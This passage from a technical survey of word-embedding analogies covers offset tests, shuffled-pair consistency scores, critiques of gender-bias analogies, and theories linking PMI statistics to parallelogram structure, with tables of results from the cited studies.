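This pattern alone doesn't show that offsets are unimportant. If France and Paris differed only by an offset shared by all country-capital pairs, they would also be quite similar. Fournier and colleagues make this point and credit it to Levy and Goldberg. A better test keeps b and b* the same and changes only the pair that supplies the offset.

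Rogers and colleagues illustrate this with the prefix "re-". They tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets from ten different verb pairs. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", "acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", and most of the others gave "marries" or "marrying". "Marry" and "remarry" were equally close in every case, so the different answers must come from differences between the offsets, even for a relation this regular.

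Rogers and colleagues also found that excluding the input words can lower the score unfairly. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which the program excludes because it appears in the question. Accuracy was only 10% when a* and b* had a similarity above 0.9, and they attribute the drop to questions of this kind.

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured in bits how much two hints help a guesser answer an analogy question. The first hint is that the answer is close to b, and the second is that it lies in the direction of the offset. A hint that halves the number of plausible candidates supplies one bit of information. With no hints, a guesser needs about 18.6 bits to identify the answer in a vocabulary of 400,000 words. Montalvão used the answer's rank among the nearest words to estimate how many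 candidates each hint leaves.

For GloVe embeddings on the Google set, closeness to b supplied 15.3 bits on average, and the offset supplied another 1.8. The split varied by relation:

| Relation | Bits from closeness | Further bits from the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Google: plurals | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Google: nationalities | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| Google: superlatives | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| BATS: inflections | 14.9 | 1.9 |
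| BATS: derivation | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| BATS: encyclopedic | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| BATS: lexicographic | 11.4 | −1.0 |

The offset helps little with plurals and a lot with superlatives. Linzen found the same pattern with different embeddings. For lexicographic relations, using the offset is worse than having no hint, because it doubles the number of plausible candidates.

These small numbers can still correspond to large differences in accuracy. For nationalities, closeness cuts the 400,000 words to the equivalent of about three and a half equally likely candidates, which gives an estimated accuracy of 30%. The offset then cuts them to about one and a half, and the estimate rises to 69%. Measured by accuracy, the offset contributes more than half of the result, even though closeness has already eliminated nearly all the wrong answers.

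### "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"

The method's flaws matter outside the study of embeddings because analogies became a popular way to demonstrate social bias. The best-known example is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). The answer in its title came from applying the ordinary offset method to the Google News embeddings.

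Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote a program to generate analogies from "she" and "he" alone. It scored every pair of words x and y by

cos(she − he, x − y), if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

This is PairDirection with a limit on the distance between the two words, so that they are related. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers considered 72 pairs appropriate to gender, such as queen and king, and at least five considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon.

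Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected to the way researchers had obtained such examples. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", an unbiased answer would presumably be "doctor". Input exclusion makes that answer impossible, so the program has to return something else, whatever the embedding contains. When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words, the offset method gave:

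| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

These new answers do not show that the embedding is free of bias. When the input words are allowed as answers, the method also answers "man is to king as woman is to what?" with "king", and its accuracy on the Google set falls from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues report that most of this drop comes from answers that repeat the second input word, as "king" does here. The answer "doctor" is therefore almost as uninformative about bias as "nurse". Nissim and colleagues sensibly conclude that embeddings do encode human biases but analogies are probably the wrong tool for detecting them.

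Less visible choices also affected the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words before filtering them further, which removed "gynecologist", the 51,839th. With their scoring rule and distance limit, the answer to the question about the doctor was "nurse" for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" for 50,000 and "gynecologist" for 100,000. A slightly stricter distance limit changed the answer for 10,000 words to "doctors".

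Researchers also chose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and others, which reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally run the query the wrong way round, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the error in a second version, but three of the six analogies in that version used a word from further down the list of answers instead of the top one. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce a result from a third version, the reported word ranked about 7,000th.

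Other evidence for gender bias doesn't depend on input exclusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation lies along the direction from "he" to "she". These positions correlated with how strongly crowd workers associated each occupation with one gender (0.51), and the positions in the Google News and GloVe embeddings agreed closely (0.81). This method measures every occupation, so nobody has to pick out striking answers.

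In the same paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the offsets of gender pairs are not parallel in practice, partly because different pairs carry different associations and some words have other meanings ("grandfather" is also a verb). They therefore combined ten pairs, including she and he, woman and man, and daughter and son, to find one direction that accounted for most of the variation among the offsets.

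### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

A shared direction among offsets can also be misleading. Schluter argues that training on context leads an embedding to group similar words together, but not to arrange them in matching positions within each group. If nationalities form one cluster and languages another, swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" leaves the average similarity among the nationalities unchanged but breaks the analogy "Danish is to Dane as French is to Frenchman". Schluter concludes that any analogies in such embeddings arise by chance.

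The argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. Skip-gram and GloVe group similar words, but they also fit how often each word occurs near particular neighbours. "Dane" presumably occurs near "Copenhagen" more often than "Frenchman" does, so the swap would make the model's predictions worse. Still, Schluter's example identifies a control that earlier tests lacked, which is to shuffle the pairs and check whether the regularity disappears.

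Fournier and colleagues built two scores around this idea. The offset concentration score (OCS) measures how parallel the offsets of a relation are. For N word pairs with offsets o₁, …, o_N, it is the average cosine similarity between two different offsets:

OCS = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(o_i, o_j)

The score is 1 if all the offsets point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are random. But it can be high even if the embedding doesn't encode which words belong together. For example, if France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0), the offsets from country to capital are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Wrongly pairing France with Beijing and China with Paris makes both offsets (10, 0) and raises their similarity to 1. The offsets are nearly parallel only because both capitals are far from both countries.

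Plots of embeddings can mislead in the same way. Researchers often reduce embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Schluter points out that if the plotted words form only two clusters, such as countries and capitals, the method will tend to pick a plane that runs through both. The lines joining countries to capitals then run in roughly the same direction, even if the countries are matched with the wrong capitals.

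The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this. Fournier and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Take the true pairs of a relation and calculate the cosine similarity between every two offsets. For 50 pairs, this gives 1,225 similarities.
2. Keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains, and calculate the similarities again.
3. Find the probability that a similarity drawn at random from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. (This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well two groups separate.)
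4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and take the average.

A score of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that every true similarity is higher than every shuffled one. For the Google News embeddings on BATS, the results were:

| Type of relation | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
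| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Shuffling removes more than half of the concentration for inflections, so their offsets depend on which words are paired. For encyclopedic relations, 86% of the concentration remains, so most of the agreement among these offsets reflects the distance between two classes of words, such as countries and capitals, and very little reflects which capital belongs to which country. When Fournier and colleagues paired the first words of encyclopedic relations with second words from a different type of relation, the OCS was 0.223, higher than for the true pairs. It was 0 when both words were random.

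As a check on the method, the researchers also calculated the PCS for already shuffled relations. It was almost exactly 0.5 for all four types, so the scores above 0.5 for the true pairs are not a by-product of how the test works.

They then compared six embeddings. Two of these draw on more than ordinary text: dict2vec uses dictionaries, and Numberbatch uses a knowledge graph called ConceptNet. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, they used the fixed embeddings that represent tokens before any context comes in. The first column below averages the offset method's accuracy over the four types of relation, and the others give the PCS:

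| Embeddings | Analogy accuracy (%) | Inflections | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram (Google News) | 27.6 | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 29.3 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 20.6 | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 12.0 | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 22.5 | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 12.4 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

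Numberbatch has the lowest analogy accuracy of the six and the highest PCS for all four types of relation. A researcher who used the standard test to find the embedding with the most consistent offsets would have ranked the best one last. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the field should stop using the standard test, but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

Offsets can have a high PCS and still be far from parallel. For inflections in the Google News embeddings, a pair of true offsets is more parallel than a shuffled pair 85% of the time, but the average cosine similarity between true offsets is 0.295, which corresponds to an angle of about 73°. The PCS measures how consistently true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, so a high score doesn't show that an offset is accurate enough to find the right word.

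This is why the PCS and Montalvão's measure sometimes disagree. The PCS is higher for derivation than for encyclopedic relations, but the offset supplies more information for encyclopedic relations (2.4 bits against 0.9). This is probably because an offset from countries to capitals rules out most words that are not capitals, which makes guessing much easier even if it doesn't single out the right capital. The PCS is designed to exclude this benefit, which shuffled pairs also have. For lexicographic relations, the offsets are slightly more parallel than chance, but they make guessing harder. Montalvão suggests that these offsets move the search to a region with more competing words.

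Researchers also disagree about whether more regular offsets would be an improvement. Rogers and colleagues suggest that some irregularity may be realistic, since people's judgements of similarity are uneven and depend on the order of comparison. More recently, however, Liu and colleagues adjusted GloVe embeddings so that analogies formed better parallelograms, and found that this made the embeddings better at predicting both the answers that people and language models gave to analogy questions and how people rated the answers.

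## Which patterns of word co-occurrence produce parallelograms?

Two word pairs form a parallelogram when, for each word in the vocabulary, going from the first member of a pair to the second changes the chance of finding that word nearby by the same factor in both pairs. If "he" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Real text meets this condition only roughly. The main theories restate the condition in different ways and give different reasons why analogies should still work despite the errors.

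### The table that skip-gram approximates

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Let #(w, c) be the number of times c occurs near w, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each word, and |D| the total number of pairs. Then

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [#(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c))]

Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "king" in 1,000 of them, "throne" in 500 and both in 50. If the words were paired by chance, they would occur together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times. The actual count is 100 times that, so the PMI is log 100, or about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of 0, and words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity.

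Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of these values. In other words, it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries. To see why, take one word w and one neighbour c, and let x = v_w · u_c. The training data contain #(w, c) real examples of this pair and, on average, k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| random ones, so the pair contributes

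#(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · [#(w) · #(c) / |D|] · log σ(−x)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

#(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · [#(w) · #(c) / |D|] · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = e^x, it follows that

v_w · u_c = x = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5 random words per real pair, the best dot product for "king" and "throne" is 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

The proof assumes that every dot product can vary independently of the others, which takes far more dimensions than real embeddings have. According to Allen (2022), *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, embeddings usually have 100 to 1,000 dimensions, while the table typically has a rank above 100,000. With so few dimensions, some dot products must miss their targets, and training penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones. The proof also assumes that the program draws random words in proportion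 to their frequency, whereas word2vec uses frequency raised to the power of 3/4, but the formula is easy to adjust for this.

The errors are considerable. With k = 1, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram embeddings missed the best possible value of the training objective by 31% with 100 numbers per word and by 7% with 1,000. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between embeddings trained on a small sample of Wikipedia and a linear projection of the PMI table.

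### From equal ratios to equal offsets

The ratios of probabilities that Pennington and colleagues used to design GloVe lead directly to parallelograms. Take these made-up probabilities:

| Neighbour | Near king | Near queen | Ratio | Near man | Near woman | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 |
| he | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4 | 1.39 |
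| she | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

"Crown" is far more common near the royal words, but this doesn't affect the ratios. If the ratios match for every neighbour c in the vocabulary, the parallelogram follows in four steps:

1. The condition is p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman). Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences: log p(c | king) − log p(c | queen) = log p(c | man) − log p(c | woman).
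2. PMI(w, c) equals log p(c | w) − log p(c), and the terms in log p(c) cancel. So PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c). The rows of the PMI table already form a parallelogram, with the last column above as their shared offset.
3. Replacing each PMI by v_w · u_c + log k gives u_c · (v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman) = 0.
4. This holds for every neighbour c. If the neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so v_king − v_queen = v_man − v_woman.

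Every step also works in reverse, so equal ratios are both necessary and sufficient for equal offsets when skip-gram vectors reproduce the table exactly. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst prove this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018).

The argument is incomplete for real embeddings because the ratios and dot products are inexact. For example, "bee" occurs much more often near "queen" than near "king", but there is no similar difference between "woman" and "man". In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) found an average error of 17% when they fitted low-dimensional vectors to PMI values. Comparing candidate answers to an analogy involves six dot products, and the gap between the best and second-best candidates is usually smaller than the error. Given these figures, one might expect the offset method to fail.

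### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues tried to explain why it doesn't, starting from a simple model of how text is generated. A point c on a sphere in d dimensions represents the current topic and moves in small random steps. At each step the model produces a word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point towards the current topic are more likely. The crucial assumption is isotropy, meaning the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, though their lengths may differ.

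Isotropy makes the sum that normalises the probabilities, Z = Σ_w exp(c · v_w), nearly the same for every topic. Two neighbouring words w and w′ share almost the same topic, so p(w, w′) is roughly the average of exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) / Z² over all topics. For a random c, the dot product in this expression has approximately a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / d. The average of the exponential of such a variable is the exponential of half its variance, which gives

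log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the first line leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

This is close to Levy and Goldberg's formula, but it doesn't need a huge number of dimensions.

The model says nothing about why the pairs of a relation should have matching ratios. Arora and colleagues take that pattern as given and add noise to it. For every pair (a, b) in a relation R, they assume that log [p(c | a) / p(c | b)] is a value r(c) that depends only on the relation, plus an error. Each word c in the vocabulary then gives one equation for the offset:

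v_c · (v_a − v_b) = d · r(c) + error

A vocabulary of n words gives n equations for only d unknown numbers. The errors largely cancel, as they do when fitting a straight line to many scattered points. This requires that the word vectors spread out well and that the errors don't line up with them. Arora and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), which is about 0.07 for their vocabulary of 68,430 words and 300 dimensions. They offer this as the reason the offset method works better on short embeddings than on count-based vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries.

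Embeddings based on the model answered 71% of the Google questions, compared with 73% for GloVe and 70% for skip-gram trained on the same text. Arora and colleagues also found the main direction among the offsets of each relation. Individual offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 to this direction and only 0.035 to the second direction. This supports a shared direction plus noise, but the noise is not small, since a vector with a cosine of 0.51 to a direction has a perpendicular component 86% as long as the vector itself. Arora and colleagues did not compare these results with shuffled pairs, so part of the shared direction may only separate two classes of words, such as countries and capitals.

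The isotropy assumption has drawn the most criticism. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that word vectors from this family of methods are neither centred on zero nor isotropic.

Korchinski and colleagues tested the assumption on the PMI table. The table's eigenvalues measure how much its entries vary along each principal direction. If the entries are dot products of d-dimensional vectors that favour no direction, all d directions must be equally strong, so the table should have d identical eigenvalues. In Wikipedia text, the eigenvalues vary widely. Korchinski and colleagues add that the leading eigenvectors have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogies, which would be surprising if the word vectors pointed in random directions.

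This rules out perfect symmetry, but for the noise-reduction argument Arora and colleagues require only that the smallest singular value of the matrix of word vectors is not a tiny fraction of the typical one. In their embeddings the two values were 11 and 34.3. Eigenvalues correspond to the squares of these numbers, so the smallest was about a tenth of the average, which is far from equal but enough for the proof. The condition that the errors don't line up with the word vectors is harder to defend. A second meaning of "queen" affects a group of related neighbours, such as "bee", "hive" and "honey", so the errors it causes are not independent.

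### How often the two words of a pair occur together

Ethayarajh and colleagues make no assumption about how word vectors are spread out. Their theorem uses the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(x | y) · p(y | x)]

The theorem states that a single offset leads from x to y for every pair in a set if and only if three conditions hold:

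1. csPMI(x, y) is the same for every pair.
2. For any two pairs, csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂).
3. For any two pairs, the rows of the four words in the PMI table lie in one plane.

A revised version of the paper states the assumptions explicitly. The dot products must match the PMI table exactly, and the main vectors and neighbour vectors must each span the space. Every word must have the same probability ρ of occurring near another copy of itself. Each word's neighbour vector u must equal λv, where v is its main vector and λ is a positive constant shared by all words.

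The proof turns the conditions into distances. Under these assumptions,

λ‖v_y − v_x‖² = (v_y − v_x) · (u_y − u_x)

= PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

= 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y)

The terms in log k cancel in the second line, and the third uses PMI(x, x) = log ρ − log p(x). Words with a higher csPMI therefore lie closer together. Condition 1 gives the two offsets the same length, condition 2 does the same for the other two sides, and condition 3 makes the shape flat. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected to a 2018 version of the theorem because equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Condition 3 addresses this problem.

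Even in a plane, though, a four-sided shape with equal opposite sides may not be a parallelogram, because it can cross itself. For example, let x₁ = (0, 0), y₁ = (3, 1), x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (4, 0). Opposite sides have equal lengths, √10 and √2, but the offsets y₁ − x₁ and y₂ − x₂ are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The three conditions are necessary for a shared offset, but they are sufficient only if something else rules out crossed shapes. The separate proof about equal ratios avoids this problem.

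The assumption that u is a positive multiple of v is also doubtful for skip-gram. It implies that a word's two vectors point the same way, but Mimno and Thompson found that the word vectors lie in a cone pointing in the opposite direction to the neighbour vectors. It also implies that the PMI table has no negative eigenvalues, but Allen and Hospedales report that tables from typical texts have them.

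As an empirical check, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated csPMI for the Google categories from Wikipedia and measured the accuracy of the offset method with skip-gram embeddings. These are eight of the 14 categories:

| Category | Mean csPMI | Variance of csPMI | Median times the pair occurs together | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | −9.8 | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4 |
| City and state | −10.1 | 2.98 | 4,483 | 74.4 |
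| Male and female | −11.2 | 2.90 | 1,855 | 83.6 |
| Plural nouns | −11.8 | 0.59 | 342.5 | 87.7 |
| Past tense | −14.8 | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1 |
| Comparative | −15.1 | 1.16 | 194 | 87.2 |
| Opposites | −15.6 | 3.00 | 49 | 55.4 |
| Currency | −15.9 | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2 |

Across all 14 categories, accuracy was higher where csPMI varied less, with a correlation of −0.70. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as support for condition 1. But in the same data, accuracy correlates almost as strongly (0.68) with the mean csPMI, which on their theory measures how close the two words of a pair are. Without currencies, the one extreme category, the correlation with the mean rises to 0.78 and the correlation with the variance weakens to −0.57. These correlations therefore can't show whether the higher accuracy comes from consistent offsets or from the closeness that inflates analogy scores in general. They also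 reflect only the lengths of the offsets, and offsets of equal length can point in different directions.

### Paraphrases and their errors

Adding word vectors can combine meanings, as when man + royal comes close to king. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, explained this through paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same neighbours as the set does when its members appear together. Under their assumptions, the paraphrase's vector is the sum of the vectors of the words in the set. One assumption is that all words are equally common, but in real text a few words are very common and most are rare. Allen notes that the explanation also leaves out how negative sampling changes what skip-gram learns.

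Allen and Hospedales drop the assumption of equal frequencies and keep track of the errors instead. They extend the definition of a paraphrase to sets of words. Two sets, W and W*, paraphrase each other if p(c | W) ≈ p(c | W*) for every neighbour c, where p(c | W) is the probability of finding c where all the words in W occur together.

They then define a word transformation, which gives "man is to king" a mathematical meaning. Two sets of words, W⁺ and W⁻, transform x into x* if x together with W⁺ paraphrases x* together with W⁻. For example, adding "royal" to "man" narrows the contexts to those that suit "king". Adding words to W⁻ works like subtracting them from x. An analogy holds if the same W⁺ and W⁻ transform a into a* and b into b*.

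A suitable choice is always available. With W⁺ = {a*} and W⁻ = {a}, the transformation of a into a* compares the set {a, a*} with itself, so it holds trivially. What remains is that {b, a*} must paraphrase {b*, a}. For the standard example, the neighbours of "woman" and "king" together must resemble the neighbours of "man" and "queen" together. The resulting equation for the embeddings is

v_a* − v_a + v_b = v_b* − C†[ρ + (σ_W − σ_W*) − (τ_W − τ_W*)]

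where W = {b, a*}, W* = {b*, a}, and C† is a matrix that projects columns of the PMI table down to embeddings. (This ρ is unrelated to the probability ρ in the csPMI theorem.) For the king and queen analogy, the error terms are:

- **Paraphrase error:** ρ(c) = log [p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king)], which measures how far the two sets differ in their neighbours.
- **Conditional dependence:** σ_W(c) = log [p(woman, king | c) / (p(woman | c) · p(king | c))], which is zero if "woman" and "king" occur independently of each other near c. The term σ_W* is the same for "man" and "queen".
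- **Mutual dependence:** τ_W = log [p(woman, king) / (p(woman) · p(king))], which is the PMI of "woman" and "king", with a matching τ_W* for "man" and "queen".

The dependence terms come in pairs with opposite signs, so they cancel if "woman" and "king" depend on each other in the same way as "man" and "queen". The shift of log k also cancels, because each set contains two words. Unlike the csPMI theorem, the derivation does not require a fixed relationship between a word's two vectors. But it assumes that the step from the PMI table to the embeddings roughly preserves sums, which Allen and Hospedales do not prove for skip-gram.

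Before the projection, the equation is an identity, which holds for any four words, related or not. It explains an analogy only if the errors are small. Adding them up for one neighbour c gives

log [p(c | queen) · p(c | man) / (p(c | king) · p(c | woman))]

This is exactly the amount by which the ratio condition fails for c. Allen and Hospedales therefore split the deviation from equal ratios into three interpretable parts. The split is useful only if the paraphrase error is small for successful analogies.

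Fournier and Dunbar tested this on the BATS analogies, using the small Wikipedia sample on which they had trained their embeddings. Only 16% of the word sets that the theory needs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within a window of five words. For the rest, the error terms are undefined, yet embeddings trained with the same window reached normal accuracy. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated missing counts and assumed a large enough text and window. But skip-gram trains only on pairs of words, so it gets no direct information about which words occur near "king" and "woman" together.

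Where the errors could be calculated, the paraphrase error was smaller than the combined dependence errors in every category. Fournier and Dunbar then ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well each pair paraphrased one side of an analogy. The average rank of the correct pair ranged from about 700,000 to 52 million, depending on the category. Most median ranks were between one and five million, so the correct pair was typically in the top few per cent but behind more than a million others. It still ranked very low among pairs that shared a word with it. Small paraphrase errors therefore do not explain how the offset method finds the right answer.

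### Which analogies should fail?

The theories place different demands on the text and on the embeddings, and so they predict different failures:

| Theory | Required of the text | Required of the embeddings | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios | Matching ratios for every neighbour | Exact PMI values | One of the words has an unrelated use |
| Arora and colleagues | Matching ratios plus random noise | Even spread, few dimensions | Noise is large or follows a pattern |
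| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Equal csPMI on opposite sides, equal self-co-occurrence | Exact PMI values, proportional word and neighbour vectors | Ambiguous words, rare pairs |
| Allen and Hospedales | Two word sets with similar neighbours and similar dependence | Sums roughly preserved | The sets differ in neighbours or in dependence |

Ethayarajh and colleagues make the most concrete predictions. They expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have several meanings, and csPMI mixes each word's meanings together. They attribute the 9% accuracy on currencies to rarity, since half of the country and currency pairs co-occur at most 19 times in Wikipedia. Small changes in such counts shift the csPMI considerably, and skip-gram also fits rare pairs less accurately. Rarity would cause trouble under any of these theories, so this failure does not favour one over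 another.

In a many-to-one relation such as city to state, one offset can lead from both San Diego and Fresno to California only if the two cities have identical neighbouring words. They don't, since "Padres" is much more common near San Diego. Yet the offset method answered 74% of the questions about cities and states correctly. Fournier and Dunbar warn that a theory built to account for such scores may be explaining a side effect of the test. They argue that a theory should instead explain the weak but real agreement between offsets.

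None of the four theories explains why ratios should match across pairs. Korchinski and colleagues try to derive the match from a model in which each attribute of a word, such as being feminine or royal, affects which words appear near it independently of the other attributes.

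## Why do analogies persist when their word pairs are removed from the text?

An embedding can complete "France is to Paris as Spain is to what?" even if no sentence in its training text contains both words of either pair. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting every sentence that contained both words of a pair and training new embeddings on the rest. Accuracy on the Google analogy questions fell from 52% to 44%. This is probably because an offset depends on how the two words of a pair relate to thousands of other words, so sentences containing both words supply only a small part of the evidence.

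### What the deletions changed

The experiment covered 26 relations: six from the Google test set and the 20 encyclopedic and lexicographic relations in BATS. Starting from a collection of web text with about 3 billion words, Chiang and colleagues made several versions for each relation:

- **Removal:** they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a listed pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal.
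- **Replacement:** they made the same deletions, but added two new sentences for each one, the first containing "Lisbon" and the second "Portugal". Each word therefore stayed about as common as before.
- **Wide removal and wide replacement:** they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, even if these belonged to different pairs.

They then trained CBOW embeddings with 300 numbers per word and applied the offset method with input exclusion. The accuracies, in percent, were:

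| Relation | Full text | Removal | Replacement | Wide removal | Wide replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 61.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| All capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Currency | 8.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| City and state | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Male and female | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Nationality | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
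| **Google average** | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| BATS: name and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| **BATS average** | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

For names and occupations (such as Plato and philosopher), wide removal deleted about a million sentences, and accuracy fell by 33 points. Adding replacement sentences restored 23 of those points, so most of the loss came from having less text containing the words, regardless of which other words appeared with them.

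Sentences containing the pairs do contribute to accuracy. When they were removed, accuracy fell by about a third on the full list of capitals and by almost half on cities and states. For "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?", the embedding still returned Spanish cities but no longer ranked Madrid first. Barcelona and Valencia were the top two answers, and Madrid was fifth. Like all standard analogy scores, these scores don't separate the effect of the offset from the closeness of the two words.

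Chiang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings learn features of each word separately. Even without sentences that mention both Madrid and Spain, "Madrid" would still occur near words for government buildings, busy cities and European culture. This is hard to reconcile with a theory like the csPMI theorem, which ties an offset to how often the two words occur together. It is easier to reconcile with the condition of equal ratios, because that condition involves every neighbour in the vocabulary and the deletions affect only a few of them.

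### Splitting a co-occurrence table into patterns

Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain this result together with three others. All of them concern the table M, whose logarithm is the PMI:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / [P(i) P(j)]

An eigenvector of M is a list v, with one number per word, that keeps its proportions when M multiplies it: Mv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Because M is symmetric, its eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, rebuild the whole table:

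M(i, j) = λ₁ v₁(i) v₁(j) + λ₂ v₂(i) v₂(j) + …

Each term adds a simple pattern to M. For example, if v₂ is positive for royal words and negative for all others, the second term raises the entry for two royal words or two non-royal words, and lowers the entry for one of each. The terms with large eigenvalues account for most of M. If we keep only the K largest terms, word i gets the K numbers √λ₁ v₁(i), …, √λ_K v_K(i). The dot products of these short vectors approximate M, so the vectors can serve as embeddings.

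For embeddings of this kind, the leading eigenvectors already separate aspects of meaning. Analogy accuracy rises with K and then levels off. It is also higher when the embeddings come from log M instead of M.

### Words as lists of attributes

In the model that Korchinski and colleagues propose, a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common, and the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on it and 1 − s if they differ. The strength s lies between 0 and 1. For words with attributes a and b,

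M = (1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂) … (1 + s_d a_d b_d)

Replacing "king" with "queen" changes the co-occurrence with "she" by a factor that depends only on the female attribute, so replacing "man" with "woman" changes it by the same factor. Earlier theories assumed these equal ratios. In this model they follow from independence, which is at least as strong an assumption.

Take two attributes, royal (a₁) and female (a₂), both with strength 0.5. The factors are 1.5 for agreement and 0.5 for disagreement, and M is:

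| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **man** | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **woman** | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **king** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
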